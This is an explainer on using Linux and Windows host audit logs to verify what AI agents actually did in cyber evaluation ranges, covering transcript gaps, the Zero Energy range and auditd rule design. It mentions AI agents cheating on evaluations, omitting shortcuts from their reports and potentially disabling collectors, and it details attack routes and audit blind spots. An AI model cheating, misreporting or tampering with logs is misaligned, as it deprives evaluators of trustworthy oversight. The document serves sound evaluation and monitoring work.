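# Host audit logs as ground truth in AI cyber evaluation ranges

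## Why an agent's transcript is not enough

A cyber range is a simulated network of real or virtual machines where people run attacks for testing or training. AI evaluators use ranges to measure how well an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, breaks into computers without human help. Experts build ranges for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) from hosts, services and vulnerabilities, usually arranged as a chain of attack steps that begins once the attacker has network access.

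Range results influence public advice, so it matters what they measure. When AISI announced in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. An evaluator can usually consult a transcript of what the agent wrote and received, and a token of success such as a stolen password. Host audit logs are a third source. Software on the machines themselves writes them, and they list the programs that started, the accounts that gained new rights and the files that programs opened.

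### A range run from start to finish

The harness is the software that runs the agent. It sends the model an objective and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with text and a tool call, typically a Linux shell command. The harness passes that command to the attack machine, where all the agent's commands start and where hacking tools are usually installed. When the command finishes, the harness stores the command and the text it returned in the transcript, then sends that text to the model, which chooses the next command.

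The agent works from the attack machine and tries to reach the target hosts, which are the machines in the range that it may try to compromise. The harness normally has no connection to the target hosts. The agent acts on them through the attack machine, and the harness receives only the text that comes back.

A run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget of time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its earlier ranges. For the final check, the evaluator often just compares the submitted string with the correct one.

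### What happens on a machine

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages the hardware, allocates memory and processor time, and controls which programs can read which files. All other programs, including shells, web servers and hacking tools, run in user space, where the processor blocks them from directly accessing the hardware or another program's memory.

A program in user space must use a system call to request anything beyond its own memory from the kernel. On Linux, `execve` runs a program file, `openat` opens a file, and `connect` requests a network connection. System calls are a good place to record activity because a program must make them to open a file or start another program, even if an attacker has disguised it or had a model write it on the spot. Code already running inside the kernel doesn't need them.

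A process is a running instance of a program. It has an ID number, its own memory and a parent, which is the process that started it. The chain of parents behind a process is called its process lineage, and is often more informative than the process itself. For example, a shell descended from an administrator's login is routine, but one descended from a web server usually means somebody has broken in.

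Each process also has a user ID, which the kernel checks to decide what the process may do. On Linux, ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator account, which passes nearly every permission check. Windows works the same way but uses longer identifiers, which it attaches to a process in an access token. Much of hacking is getting a process to run under an ID that the attacker has no right to use.

### What the transcript leaves out

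Suppose an agent writes a script called `exploit.py`, runs it against a web server in the range and gets back the single word "done". The transcript contains only the script, the command and that word. On the server, the attack may have opened a shell, used a second flaw to become root, copied the password file and installed a hidden login. It may also have done nothing. The model wrote the line that prints "done" before the attack ran, and a careless script prints it whether or not the attack works. The transcript would be the same in both cases, but a record from the web server would differ.

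The transcript can also miss what background processes do. An agent can start a listener, a program that waits for incoming connections, on the attack machine, and the harness gets its shell prompt back immediately. If a target connects an hour later and the listener sends it a prepared list of commands, the target runs them without a corresponding tool call. A task the agent schedules on a target also runs without its own tool call, and may run even after the agent has submitted its answer.

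Harnesses also shorten long outputs, because a model can read only so much at a time. If the harness stores just the shortened version, the middle of a long network scan is lost. Evaluators can prevent this by storing the full output separately, but that won't capture output the agent sent to a file on a target and never displayed. When a command exceeds its time limit, the transcript records a timeout, even though the program may have finished its work on the target.

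A transcript contains the tool calls and outputs that the harness logged, along with messages in which the agent describes its work. The agent can be wrong in these messages or leave out a shortcut it took. This is a practical worry, since AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even the logged output deserves some caution, because it comes from programs on machines that the agent partly controls, and anyone can make a terminal display the line that normally confirms root access without having that access.

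Transect, an open-source tool from AISI, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. This guards against misreadings, but it can't reveal events missing from the transcript.

### What a flag or a hash proves

Many tests end with the agent submitting a flag, a secret string that the evaluator hides where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. The practice comes from capture-the-flag contests, where human hackers compete to collect these strings. A long random flag is practically impossible to guess, so an agent that submits the right one has obtained it somewhere. It may have read the protected file, or it may have found the flag in a forgotten backup, the remains of an earlier run or a configuration file that the evaluator left within reach.

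A password hash works in much the same way. It is the output of a one-way function applied to a password, and the operating system stores it in place of the password. The Windows form, the NT hash, is a string of 32 hexadecimal digits. An administrator's hash is a sensible objective because some Windows login protocols accept the hash as proof of identity, so whoever steals it can often log in without learning the password.

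However, an attacker can get the administrator's NT hash in four ways, all of which produce the same 32 digits. The attacker can copy the account database from a domain controller, the server that holds the accounts of a Windows network. With the right privileges, the attacker can instead pose as a second domain controller and request a copy of the account data over the network. The attacker can also read the hash from the memory of a machine on which the administrator has logged in. Finally, because Windows adds no random data when it computes an NT hash, an attacker who learns the password can calculate the hash on another computer without touching the database.

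| Question | Transcript | Flag or hash | Host record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which commands did the agent send? | Yes | No | Only through the programs they started |
| Did the agent reach the objective? | Often, partly on the agent's word | Yes | Usually, if it covers the last machine |
| By which route? | In part | No | Yes, on the machines that keep one |
| What did an exploit do on the target? | Only what it printed | No | Programs started, rights gained, files opened |
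| Why did the agent do it? | The reasons the agent stated | No | No |

The last row is the reason to keep the transcript. A host record can contain a thousand failed logins without showing what the agent was trying to find out.

### Zero Energy

In AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, much can depend on the route an agent takes. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. It has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines: one for the corporate network, one for management and one for research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection.

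The models started on an attack machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, with network access but no login for the Windows domains. To succeed, they had to recover and supply the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, adds that the range took five months to prepare and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

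The models started from a better position than AISI had intended. A router should discard traffic that comes from outside the network but carries an internal source address. Help Net Security explains that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models fake connections that appeared to come from within the range. They could then reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly from the Kali machine, without first compromising the external hosts. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise".

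So the 23 successes are good evidence that these models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal services, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. More repetitions would not have helped, because a fault in the range would still be present in each run. AISI evidently draws the same distinction, since Mathur reports that the next version will test outside and inside starting positions separately.

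The hash could not have exposed the fault, because it would have been correct either way. A list of expected steps might have. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises ranges with "known completion paths", where an evaluator can notice that an agent has reached step five without passing step two. Zero Energy had no such list. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the range has no deliberately planted route to compromise. In a range like this, evaluators learn the route from the run itself. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays, from another outlet's summary, that the NCSC had found no complete route when it reviewed the design, and adds that AISI's own review had missed the router error.

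They can try to learn it from the transcript, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. That count probably includes text the model reread at many steps, so the transcript is shorter, but a person still could not closely read twelve transcripts of that length. AISI also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a general move to real-time monitoring after agents in an earlier evaluation acted against real people. Neither Help Net Security nor Mathur reports how AISI discovered the misconfiguration or what data it kept from the hosts.

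Records from the bypassed hosts could have shown whether the agent took the planned route in each run. An agent that went through an external host should have left traces in that host's records, such as a shell descending from a web server process or a login that no legitimate user made. A successful run without such traces suggests that the agent bypassed the host. Records from the internal servers could have provided further evidence. If a domain controller logs a connection from an internal machine's address, but that machine's own records show no process opening a connection at that moment, then either the address was false or a device along the way rewrote it. In both cases, the evaluator knows which connection to investigate. A traffic capture at the router would have revealed this particular fault more directly, but it would not have shown what the agent did on the servers afterwards.

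Both inferences rely on something being absent from a record, so they hold only if the collector, the software that records host events, was working at the time. One way to check this is to trigger a harmless event at known intervals and confirm that it is recorded. This is called a witness event, a term that also covers any host event whose presence shows that a given action took place.

How the models got the hash also affects how much the other caveats matter. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes in memory, because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The lack of Credential Guard could matter a great deal if the models took the hash from memory, but much less if they copied it from the account database. The missing patches matter only if a run exploited a flaw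 that one of them fixes.

### Three kinds of event, and a caution about "ground truth"

Most of these questions are about three kinds of host event: process creation, privilege change and file access. A process creation event records which program started, with which arguments, under which user ID and from which parent process. In the `exploit.py` example, this event distinguishes a real break-in from a script that merely printed "done". A privilege change occurs when a process gains rights it did not have before, as when an ordinary user's shell becomes root, and it marks the moment an attack on a machine succeeds. File access events record when particular files are read or written. They can connect a stolen flag to the process that read it, or show that nobody opened the protected file and that the flag must have come from elsewhere.

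Evaluators often call a record of such events ground truth. The term comes from remote sensing, where researchers check satellite images against measurements taken on the ground, which can also be wrong. Here it means the best available account of what happened on the hosts, which evaluators use to check other accounts. This account can still be incomplete or wrong. The kernel holds new records in a limited buffer and may discard some when the machine is busy. An evaluator may have forgotten to add the rule that would have recorded the decisive event. The clocks on two machines may differ by several seconds, which is enough to make a theft appear to happen before the break-in that made it possible. An agent that gains root on a target can also stop the collector or edit its files, so the record is most at risk on the machines where the attack succeeded.

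## Choosing which events to record

A server makes too many system calls to record them all, so an evaluator has to decide before a run which ones to log. It is safer to choose the events needed to answer the question the score depends on than to enable whatever looks relevant in a collector's list. The latter can produce an enormous log that still lacks the record needed to answer that question.

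### From a scoring question to witness events

Every Linux machine runs root processes all the time, and the kernel doesn't distinguish the agent's from the rest. To determine whether the agent became root on a host, the evaluator therefore has to break the question into facts that the host can record: a process ran with user ID 0, it ran a command that the agent chose, and it traces back to the agent's activity. Without the last condition, the evaluator could mistake a shell belonging to a simulated administrator, or to the scripts that set up the range, for a successful attack.

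The evaluator then lists the routes by which the agent could bring these facts about and, for each one, looks for an operation the agent can't avoid. If a route involves starting a program, for example, that operation is a system call such as `execve`. The evaluator checks this call as a candidate witness event. If harmless activity leaves the same record, the evaluator has to record more fields or a second event to distinguish the two. If another route to root leaves no such record, the evaluator has to find a witness event for that route or note a blind spot.

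Establishing what happened on a host often takes more than one record. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate intrusions, defines a witness as a combination of records that is enough to establish an action. In one of its cases, a file record shows that a process created `error2.aspx` on a web server, but identifies the process only by an internal ID. A process record links that ID to `w3wp.exe`, part of Microsoft's web server, so both records are needed to show that `w3wp.exe` created the file. Of the actions that the full logs could support, 70.1% needed at least two records, and 63.4% had several sufficient combinations. It therefore makes sense to write down a sufficient combination of events, or witness set, for each route.

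Software generated those logs from 56 reconstructed attacks, so live hosts may give different percentages. In the same experiment, when Wang and colleagues gave credit for any one related record, the share of actions that GPT-5.5's reports supported rose from 41.4% to 50.7%, although the reports had not changed.

An evaluator can find out what traces an action leaves by performing it on a copy of the host. Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CAM-LDS* to build a public dataset of attack traces on Linux. They created the machines afresh for each run, waited 15 minutes for startup activity to settle, and left at least 15 seconds between scripted attack steps so that late records would be matched to the right step. They then removed every event identical to one from the ten idle minutes before the attack. This filtering can delete real attack traces that match background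 activity, so the unfiltered logs are worth keeping too.

Re-running attack steps also helps after the fact. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that reads logs, infers the attack steps and executes them in an isolated environment to check whether they work. An evaluator who doubts a witness set could similarly run the suspected action and see whether it leaves those records.

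### Process creation

Linux normally starts a program in two steps. A process first copies itself with `fork` or `clone`. The copy has a new process ID but runs the same program until it calls `execve`, which replaces the program and keeps the process ID. For example, when someone types `ls`, the shell forks and the copy calls `execve` to run `ls`.

A fork record links a child to its parent but does not identify a new program. An `execve` record contains the program and its arguments, but some processes never call `execve` and others call it several times. Collecting only `execve` records can break the process lineage. A program meant to run in the background often forks and lets the original process exit, and the kernel then gives the orphan a new parent, usually process 1. Anything the orphan starts later appears to descend from process 1, and the link to the web server is lost. Windows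 normally creates a process and loads its program in one operation, though the caller can specify a different process as the parent.

A process creation record should contain the program's full path and its arguments, which distinguish `cat notes.txt` from `cat /etc/shadow`, the file where Linux keeps password hashes. It should also include the working directory, because `cat flag.txt` refers to a different file in each directory. The user fields should include both the real ID, which normally identifies the user who started the process, and the effective ID, which the kernel uses for most permission checks. The parent's process ID links each process to the one that started it. The record also needs the start time, because Linux reuses process IDs and two unrelated processes in a long run may have the same one.

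Linux also keeps a login ID, which a process inherits from the original login and retains even if the user becomes root, so it can tie a root shell to an account. In the CAM-LDS record of a web server exploit, the login ID is 4294967295. According to the manual page *audit.rules(7)*, that is how the audit system prints −1, the value for an unset login ID. Services that start at boot don't come from a login, so an unset login ID on a shell is a reason to check its parent processes.

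None of these fields helps with code that runs inside an existing process. A creation event occurs only when something requests a new process or a new program from the kernel, so an exploit that makes a web server execute injected instructions doesn't produce one. The same is true of a script that calls only its interpreter's own functions, commands such as `echo` that a shell carries out itself, and the functions built into an implant, a remote-control program that an attacker leaves on a host.

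In an example from Landauer and colleagues, an attacker read `/etc/shadow` in a remote desktop session, and the audit log contained `cat` and the file name. When the attacker fetched the same file through an implant, `cat` never ran, and the log showed only that a program at `/opt/tool` had opened the file. Code like this implant still needs system calls to reach files and the network, so the log has to record file and network events to capture its activity.

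### Privilege change

On Linux, a process can change its user ID with `setuid` and related calls, but the kernel allows this only if the process already has the right to make that change. Most of these calls lower privileges, as when an SSH server, which handles remote logins and runs as root, switches to the user's ID after checking the password or key. A call that raises privileges is a good witness event, provided the collector records the IDs from before and after.

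A process can also run a program that carries extra rights. If root owns a program file marked setuid, anyone who runs it gets a process with effective ID 0. `sudo` and `passwd` work like this. The change happens during `execve`, without a `setuid` call, and the creation record shows an ordinary real ID next to an effective ID of 0. Linux can also attach single root powers, called capabilities, to a file. Neither ID changes then, and only a capability field would reveal the extra rights. Every user who changes a password runs `passwd` as root, so running a setuid program isn't in itself a break-in. The witness set needs the events that follow, such as the start of a root shell whose parent is the setuid program.

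The hardest privilege change to record is one made inside the kernel. The kernel keeps each process's user IDs in its own memory, and an exploit for a kernel flaw can overwrite them. The process makes no system call to change its IDs, so the change produces no event. It shows only as a mismatch between events, such as when a process opens one file under user ID 33 and the next under user ID 0, with no identity call or setuid program in between. If the process forks first, the mismatch is between parent and child. To catch it, the collector must attach user IDs to every event, not just to process creation. Even then, a mismatch isn't conclusive, because losing the record of a legitimate change produces the same one.

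An agent can gain control of a root process without any process changing its rights. The first CAM-LDS scenario has six routes from a web server's account to root, which makes it a useful test for a list of witness events. Two routes go through setuid programs. One of these exploits `pkexec`, and the other uses a careless `sudo` setting that lets users run `dmesg`, from which they can open a shell. A third route uses a stolen SSH key for a privileged account. In the other three, the attacker plants commands where root will run them, using a service definition, a scheduled script or a flaw in the way Linux rotates its log files. A list built only on privilege changes would miss these last three routes. Their witness set is the write to the planted file and the root process that later descends from the scheduler or service manager.

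Because the question is about root on this host, the record also has to identify any container the process ran in. A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel, and with Docker's default settings, root inside a container has user ID 0, the same as root on the host. If the record omits the container, a process that has root only inside a container may appear to have root on the host.

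Windows has its own versions of these changes. A logon creates a session and an access token that the session's processes inherit, so a new logon under another account is the nearest thing to a new identity. A process can also borrow another user's token, which Windows calls impersonation. This may affect only one thread, in which case the process's user field stays the same. A token can also hold special privileges, such as the right to read the memory of other users' processes, and Windows can record a logon that receives them.

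The integrity level is a rank, usually low, medium, high or system, that limits what a process may modify. An administrator's programs normally run at medium, but Windows can start one at high if the user approves. The user name is the same at both levels, so a record without the integrity level would not show the change. Kernel exploits on Windows often copy the token of a system process, and the evaluator can again detect this only from a mismatch between records.

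### Opening a file and using its contents

A process normally opens a file, then reads or writes through the handle that the kernel returns. The kernel checks permissions when the file is opened, and logs usually record only that step. According to Debian's manual for the Linux audit tool, file watches omit read and write calls because they would overwhelm the logs, and instead check which permission the process requested when it opened the file. An event labelled as a read therefore means that a process requested read permission when opening the file.

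A logged file open is weak evidence that anybody used the file's contents. A recursive search opens thousands of files and may print two lines. Backup programs and virus scanners open files that no person looks at, and a program may open a file just to check its type. Even a completed read shows only that the bytes reached a process, which may have discarded them. A process can also read a file without opening it by name, either through an open handle inherited from its parent or, if it runs as root, by reading the raw disk.

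Failed opens are worth recording and take few resources to record. If a process can't open `/etc/shadow`, and a few minutes later a descendant of the same shell can, the evaluator can tell roughly when the privilege change happened.

Collectors should record renames as well as writes, because an attacker can replace a file without writing to it, usually by writing a new file elsewhere and renaming it over the old one. In one CAM-LDS variant, the attacker downloads a modified login module and moves it into place with `mv`, which leaves a backdoor in the system's password check. A collector that recorded only writes to the original module could miss this, so rename events should include both the old and the new name. Collectors should also record changes to symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. In another scenario, the attacker redirects the Firefox link to a program that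 opens a remote shell before starting the browser.

### Canary files and strings

An evaluator can make file evidence much stronger by planting something that only an intruder should touch. A canary file has no legitimate use, so a record of it being opened is worth investigating once the evaluator has ruled out backup programs and scanners. A canary string is a unique piece of text placed inside a file or database. If the string appears in the agent's transcript, the agent has obtained the contents, which a file-open event alone can't prove.

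Irregular, an AI security lab, published the first full design of its *FrontierCyber* benchmark in June 2026, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reported. The benchmark tests models on real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws, so it has no list of expected steps to check a run against. Every challenge has a hidden flag or canary value that the system reveals only on success. To track partial progress, Irregular adds canary strings, unique files, database markers and distinctive application names.

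In one challenge, the model attacks a phone through its browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never completes the challenge. Although this evidence comes from the transcript, it is trustworthy because the model is very unlikely to have guessed the name.

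A canary string, like a flag, doesn't show how the agent reached the data. Evaluators can narrow down the possibilities by putting different strings in the protected file, its backup and the database, for instance, and by changing all of them before every run. The absence of a string is weak evidence that the agent didn't reach the data, because the agent may have compressed or encrypted the file before moving it, or read the string without repeating it.

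### How often attack commands leave traces

CAM-LDS is one of the few studies to measure how much a well-instrumented Linux network records. Landauer and colleagues ran seven scenarios covering 81 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, and collected logs and alerts from 18 sources. For each of the 243 attack steps, they searched the logs for words from the attacker's command.

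| Where the command appeared | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs and at least one other log | 42 | 17.3% |
| Audit logs only | 73 | 30.0% |
| Other logs only | 5 | 2.1% |
| Nowhere, but the step left other records | 78 | 32.1% |
| Nowhere, and the step left no records | 45 | 18.5% |

The audit logs contained 115 of the 120 commands that left a trace anywhere, so they are the obvious first source on Linux. The other five mostly involved tools that ran on the attacker's own machine, such as a web scanner that put its name in every request. But half of all steps left no trace of the command, so evaluators have to identify those steps by their effects, such as opened files, new accounts and changed settings.

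These figures depend on how the team counted. One matching word was enough, which is generous. But the team excluded very common words such as `id`, a command attackers run to confirm that they are root, so a step consisting only of that command could never match. The team also chose techniques that it expected to leave traces, so the share of steps that leave no trace could well be higher across all techniques. Some of the 45 silent steps are preparations made outside the monitored machines, such as starting a listener. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator also owns the attack machine and can record those steps there.

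Intrusion alerts are a poor substitute for chosen witness events. Two detection systems using their default rules raised a warning of at least low severity for only 43 of the 198 steps that left records. Recording everything can make the logs unwieldy, since a single vulnerability scan on one host produced more than 40,000 audit events.

### A four-step path

Suppose an agent breaks into a web server, becomes root, reads the credential file and logs in to a second host. The table lists events that show each step happened, regardless of which collector records them.

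| Step | Witness events | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Web foothold | A request to the vulnerable page, then a shell under the web server's account that descends from the web server process | Code that stays inside the web server process; a site that starts shells in normal use |
| Rise to root | A process with effective ID 0 in the same lineage, with the identity call or setuid program that explains it | Changes inside the kernel; commands planted for a root scheduler; root inside a container |
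| Credential file read | That root process opens `/etc/shadow` for reading, and a canary string from the file appears later | An open without a read; a copy of the file in a backup; a read from the raw disk |
| Login to a second host | An outgoing connection on the first host, and a successful login on the second from the first host's address | A legitimate login with the same account; a connection that only passes through the first host |

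CAM-LDS contains real records for most of this path. In the recorded attack on ZoneMinder, a video surveillance program, the web server received a request at 11:31:05. Fifteen seconds later, the audit log shows a shell looking for Python under user ID 33, the web server's account. The shell's record identifies its parent process only by number, so the evaluator needs the parent's own record to confirm that the parent belonged to the web server.

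Later in that scenario, one line in the authentication log records the user `webadmin` running `cat /etc/shadow` as root through `sudo`. The line is convenient because it covers both root access and the credential file, but `sudo` wrote it, so an exploit that bypasses `sudo` would leave nothing in that log. The line also shows only that `sudo` accepted the command, so the open event is still needed to confirm that the file was opened.

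The last step is the hardest to link to the others, because process lineage doesn't continue from one machine to another. An SSH server usually logs the source address and port of each login. The `connect` call on the first host includes the destination but not the source port, which the kernel normally picks, so the collector should also record the connection's local address and port. The evaluator can then match the login to one process on the first host.

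After reading the file, the agent still has to recover a password from the hashes before it can log in, because Linux doesn't accept a hash as a password. It can do this on the attack machine without touching either target. If the evaluator records only the targets, the login will look the same whether the agent cracked a stolen hash, guessed a weak password or found the password in a configuration file. A process-creation event for a password cracker on the attack machine, with the name of the hash file among its arguments, would help to tell these apart.

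## Recording Linux hosts with the audit system

The Linux kernel's built-in audit system can record most of the witness events in the four-step path without changes to the programs on the host. Administrators load a list of rules with the `auditctl` command. The kernel checks system calls against these rules and writes a record when a call matches one. A background program called auditd stores the records.

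### From system call to disk

Suppose the agent has become root on the web server and runs `cat /etc/shadow`, and the evaluator has loaded an audit rule for that file. To open the file, `cat` calls `openat`. The kernel saves the call's number and arguments at the start, then saves the path and inode (the file system's number for the file) as it looks up the file. Just before the call returns, the kernel compares these details with its rules, and the first matching rule determines whether it writes a record. The file is already open by then, because auditing does not block calls.

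The kernel queues the record in its own memory. A kernel thread, kauditd, sends queued records to auditd over a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and user-space programs. auditd appends them to `/var/log/audit/audit.log` and can also pass them to plugins. One plugin, `audisp-remote`, forwards records to the auditd on another machine (Grubb, *auditd(8)*, 2021).

`cat` continues as soon as its records are in the queue, without waiting for them to reach the disk. The queue can therefore overflow if programs make audited calls faster than kauditd and auditd can empty it (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, *Ellipsis*, 2022).

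### When the queue fills

According to the kernel's source code, in Faith's *audit.c*, a process that is about to add a record to a full queue has to sleep until there is room. If there is still no room when the wait time runs out, the kernel drops the record and adds one to a counter called `lost`. When the queue is full, the kernel immediately drops records from code that can't safely sleep. The wait time applies to each record separately, so an event made of several records can delay a process several times.

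Grubb's *auditctl(8)* (2023) documents the main settings. The backlog limit, `-b`, is 64 records by default. One program start usually produces six or seven records, so the default queue holds only about ten program starts. The wait time, `--backlog_wait_time`, is 60 seconds by default, but the option takes kernel timer ticks, so a value of 60,000 means one minute on a kernel with 1,000 ticks per second and four minutes on one with 250.

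A long wait preserves records but freezes programs on the target. If this makes a web server stop answering in the middle of an attack, or a command exceed the harness's time limit, the recording has changed the result of the test. The kernel keeps the total time that processes have spent waiting in a counter called `backlog_wait_time_actual`. In *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, Grubb recommends clearing this total periodically to reveal new waiting after a change of settings. An evaluator can also clear it before each run.

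The failure mode, set with `-f`, determines what else the kernel does when it loses a record. With 0 it does nothing more; with 1, the default, it prints a message to the kernel log; and with 2 it deliberately crashes the machine. *auditctl(8)* suggests 2 for secure environments. In a range, that would let an agent crash a target by flooding the queue, so 1 is usually better, provided the evaluator reads the counters with `auditctl -s` before and after the run.

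The log can be incomplete even when the `lost` value is zero. If no auditd is connected, the kernel prints records to its own log at a limited rate. It also keeps them in a holding queue for the next auditd, but only if the host booted with the parameter `audit=1`. Without that parameter, it discards them without counting them. The counter also excludes records lost after the kernel hands them over. Steve Grubb (2013) explained on the audit mailing list that `-f` covers only kernel failures, and that the settings in auditd's configuration file govern the rest.

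| Point of loss | Relevant setting | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel queue full | `-b`, `--backlog_wait_time` | `lost` rises |
| No auditd, host booted with `audit=1` | `-b`, which also limits the holding queue | `lost` rises once the holding queue is full |
| No auditd, host booted without `audit=1` | The boot parameter | Some copies in the kernel log, no count |
| auditd's queue for plugins full | `q_depth`, `overflow_action` | A system log warning, if `overflow_action` asks for one |
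| Log disk full | `disk_full_action` | Usually a system log warning |

The plugin queue holds 2,000 events by default, according to Grubb's *auditd.conf(5)* (2025). The same page recommends a separate disk partition for the logs where the audit trail is essential. In a range, this also prevents an agent from stopping auditd's logging by filling the main disk. Setting `max_log_file_action` to `keep_logs` prevents auditd from overwriting old logs during a long run.

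### A rule set for a target host

Before writing rules, the evaluator should add `audit=1` to the kernel's boot parameters, since the kernel may otherwise be unable to audit processes that started before auditd. The evaluator should also check the output of `auditctl -l` for a `never,task` rule, which makes every new process skip all audit rules. Many systems install this rule by default to save a little processor time.

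The following file covers the host events in the first three steps of the example path on a 64-bit x86 machine. It belongs in `/etc/audit/rules.d/`, where `augenrules` combines all the files into one list. The canary's path is invented.

```
# Delete old rules, enlarge the queue, print failures to the kernel log
-D
-b 8192
-f 1

# Program starts where an ordinary user gets root's effective ID
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -C uid!=euid -F euid=0 -F key=setuid
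-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S execve,execveat -C uid!=euid -F euid=0 -F key=setuid

# All other program starts
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F key=exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S execve,execveat -F key=exec

# Identity changes
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S setuid,setreuid,setresuid -F key=identity
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S setuid,setreuid,setresuid -F key=identity
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S setuid32,setreuid32,setresuid32 -F key=identity

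# The credential file and a canary file
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/etc/shadow -F perm=rwa -F key=credential
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -F path=/etc/shadow -F perm=rwa -F key=credential
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/srv/backup/staff.csv -F perm=rwa -F key=canary
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -F path=/srv/backup/staff.csv -F perm=rwa -F key=canary

# Files opened through io_uring
-a always,io_uring -S openat,openat2 -F key=uring

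# Refuse further changes until the next reboot
-e 2
```

In each rule, `-a always,exit` makes the kernel write a record when a matching system call returns, `-S` lists the calls, and each `-F` or `-C` adds a condition. The key is a label that appears in the record, so `ausearch -k canary` finds every event from the canary rules.

Most rules come in pairs because a 64-bit kernel usually also runs 32-bit programs, which use different system call numbers. For example, `execve` is number 59 in the 64-bit table and 11 in the 32-bit one. With only the `b64` rule, an agent could use a 32-bit program to start another program without leaving an `exec` record. The 32-bit table also has two versions of each identity call, an old one and a newer one ending in `32`.

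The order of the rules matters because the kernel stops at the first match. The `setuid` rules use `-C` to compare the real user ID with the effective one, and they come first because the general `exec` rules would otherwise catch the same events and give them the less informative key. The evaluator can also record `fork`, `vfork`, `clone` and `clone3` to preserve process lineage when a process forks without starting a new program. These calls return the child's process ID. Programs also use `clone` to create threads, so recording these calls adds many records.

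An identity record contains the IDs after the call and the value the process requested. An evaluator has to get the earlier IDs from a previous event of the same process. Ordinary syscall records also contain the process's real and effective IDs, so an evaluator can check them for the unexplained ID changes that a kernel exploit leaves behind.

In the file rules, `perm=rwa` covers requests to read or write the file and changes to its attributes, such as permissions. In older guides, these rules use `-w`, which still works but is deprecated because it makes the kernel evaluate the rule on every system call. Adnan (2023) reported on the audit mailing list that limiting watches to the relevant calls made a "massive performance difference" and produced the same events. The `arch` condition must come before `perm` for `auditctl` to choose the right calls.

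A file rule applies to an inode, so it covers access through any other name for that inode. A copy has its own inode and needs its own rule. The canary must exist before the rules load because `auditctl` can't watch a missing file, according to Debian's *laurel-audit-rules*. By default, `auditctl` stops loading at the first error, which could leave out every later rule, including the lock. The `-c` option makes it continue and still report failure at the end. The `-i` option also makes it continue but is riskier because it always reports success.

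The `io_uring` rule covers an interface that lets a program submit a batch of operations to the kernel instead of making a system call for each. The exit-list rules don't cover those operations. Few programs open files this way, so the rule should add little to the log.

The fourth step needs a record of the outgoing connection. Adding a pair of rules for `connect` records the destination but not the local port, which the evaluator still has to get from another collector. It is best not to limit these rules to successful calls, because programs often start a connection without waiting for it to complete, and the kernel then returns a code that the audit system counts as a failure.

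Once `-e 2` has taken effect, even root can't change the rules or the queue settings without a reboot, and the kernel records each rejected attempt. By default, auditd tries to turn off kernel auditing when it exits, but the kernel rejects that request while the configuration is locked. The lock does not protect the log file, auditd itself, or the `lost` counter, which Faith's code lets a process with audit control rights reset at any time. A reset leaves a record containing the old value, so the evaluator should search for such records before trusting a low count.

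The evaluator can find most mistakes in the audit rules by performing each action they should record on a copy of the host, from both a 64-bit and a 32-bit program, and then searching the log for the matching rule's key.

### Reading an event

The kernel usually describes one system call in several records. *What You Need to Know About Linux Auditing* (Nyckowski, 2022) shows an event with four records, all marked `08/16/2022 01:01:40.493:5128`. The part before the last colon is the time, to the millisecond, and 5128 is the event's serial number. In the raw log, the time appears as seconds since the start of 1970. The table lists the most useful fields.

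| Record | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SYSCALL | `syscall=newfstatat success=yes` | The process asked for information about a file and got it |
| SYSCALL | `a0=0x1 a3=0x1000` | The file was the one already open as handle 1, the standard output |
| SYSCALL | `ppid=153151 pid=153153` | The parent process and the process itself |
| SYSCALL | `auid=john uid=root euid=root` | The login user was john, and the process ran as root |
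| SYSCALL | `exe=/usr/sbin/autrace key=(null)` | The program was `autrace`, and no rule key applied |
| CWD | `cwd=/tmp/a` | The working directory |
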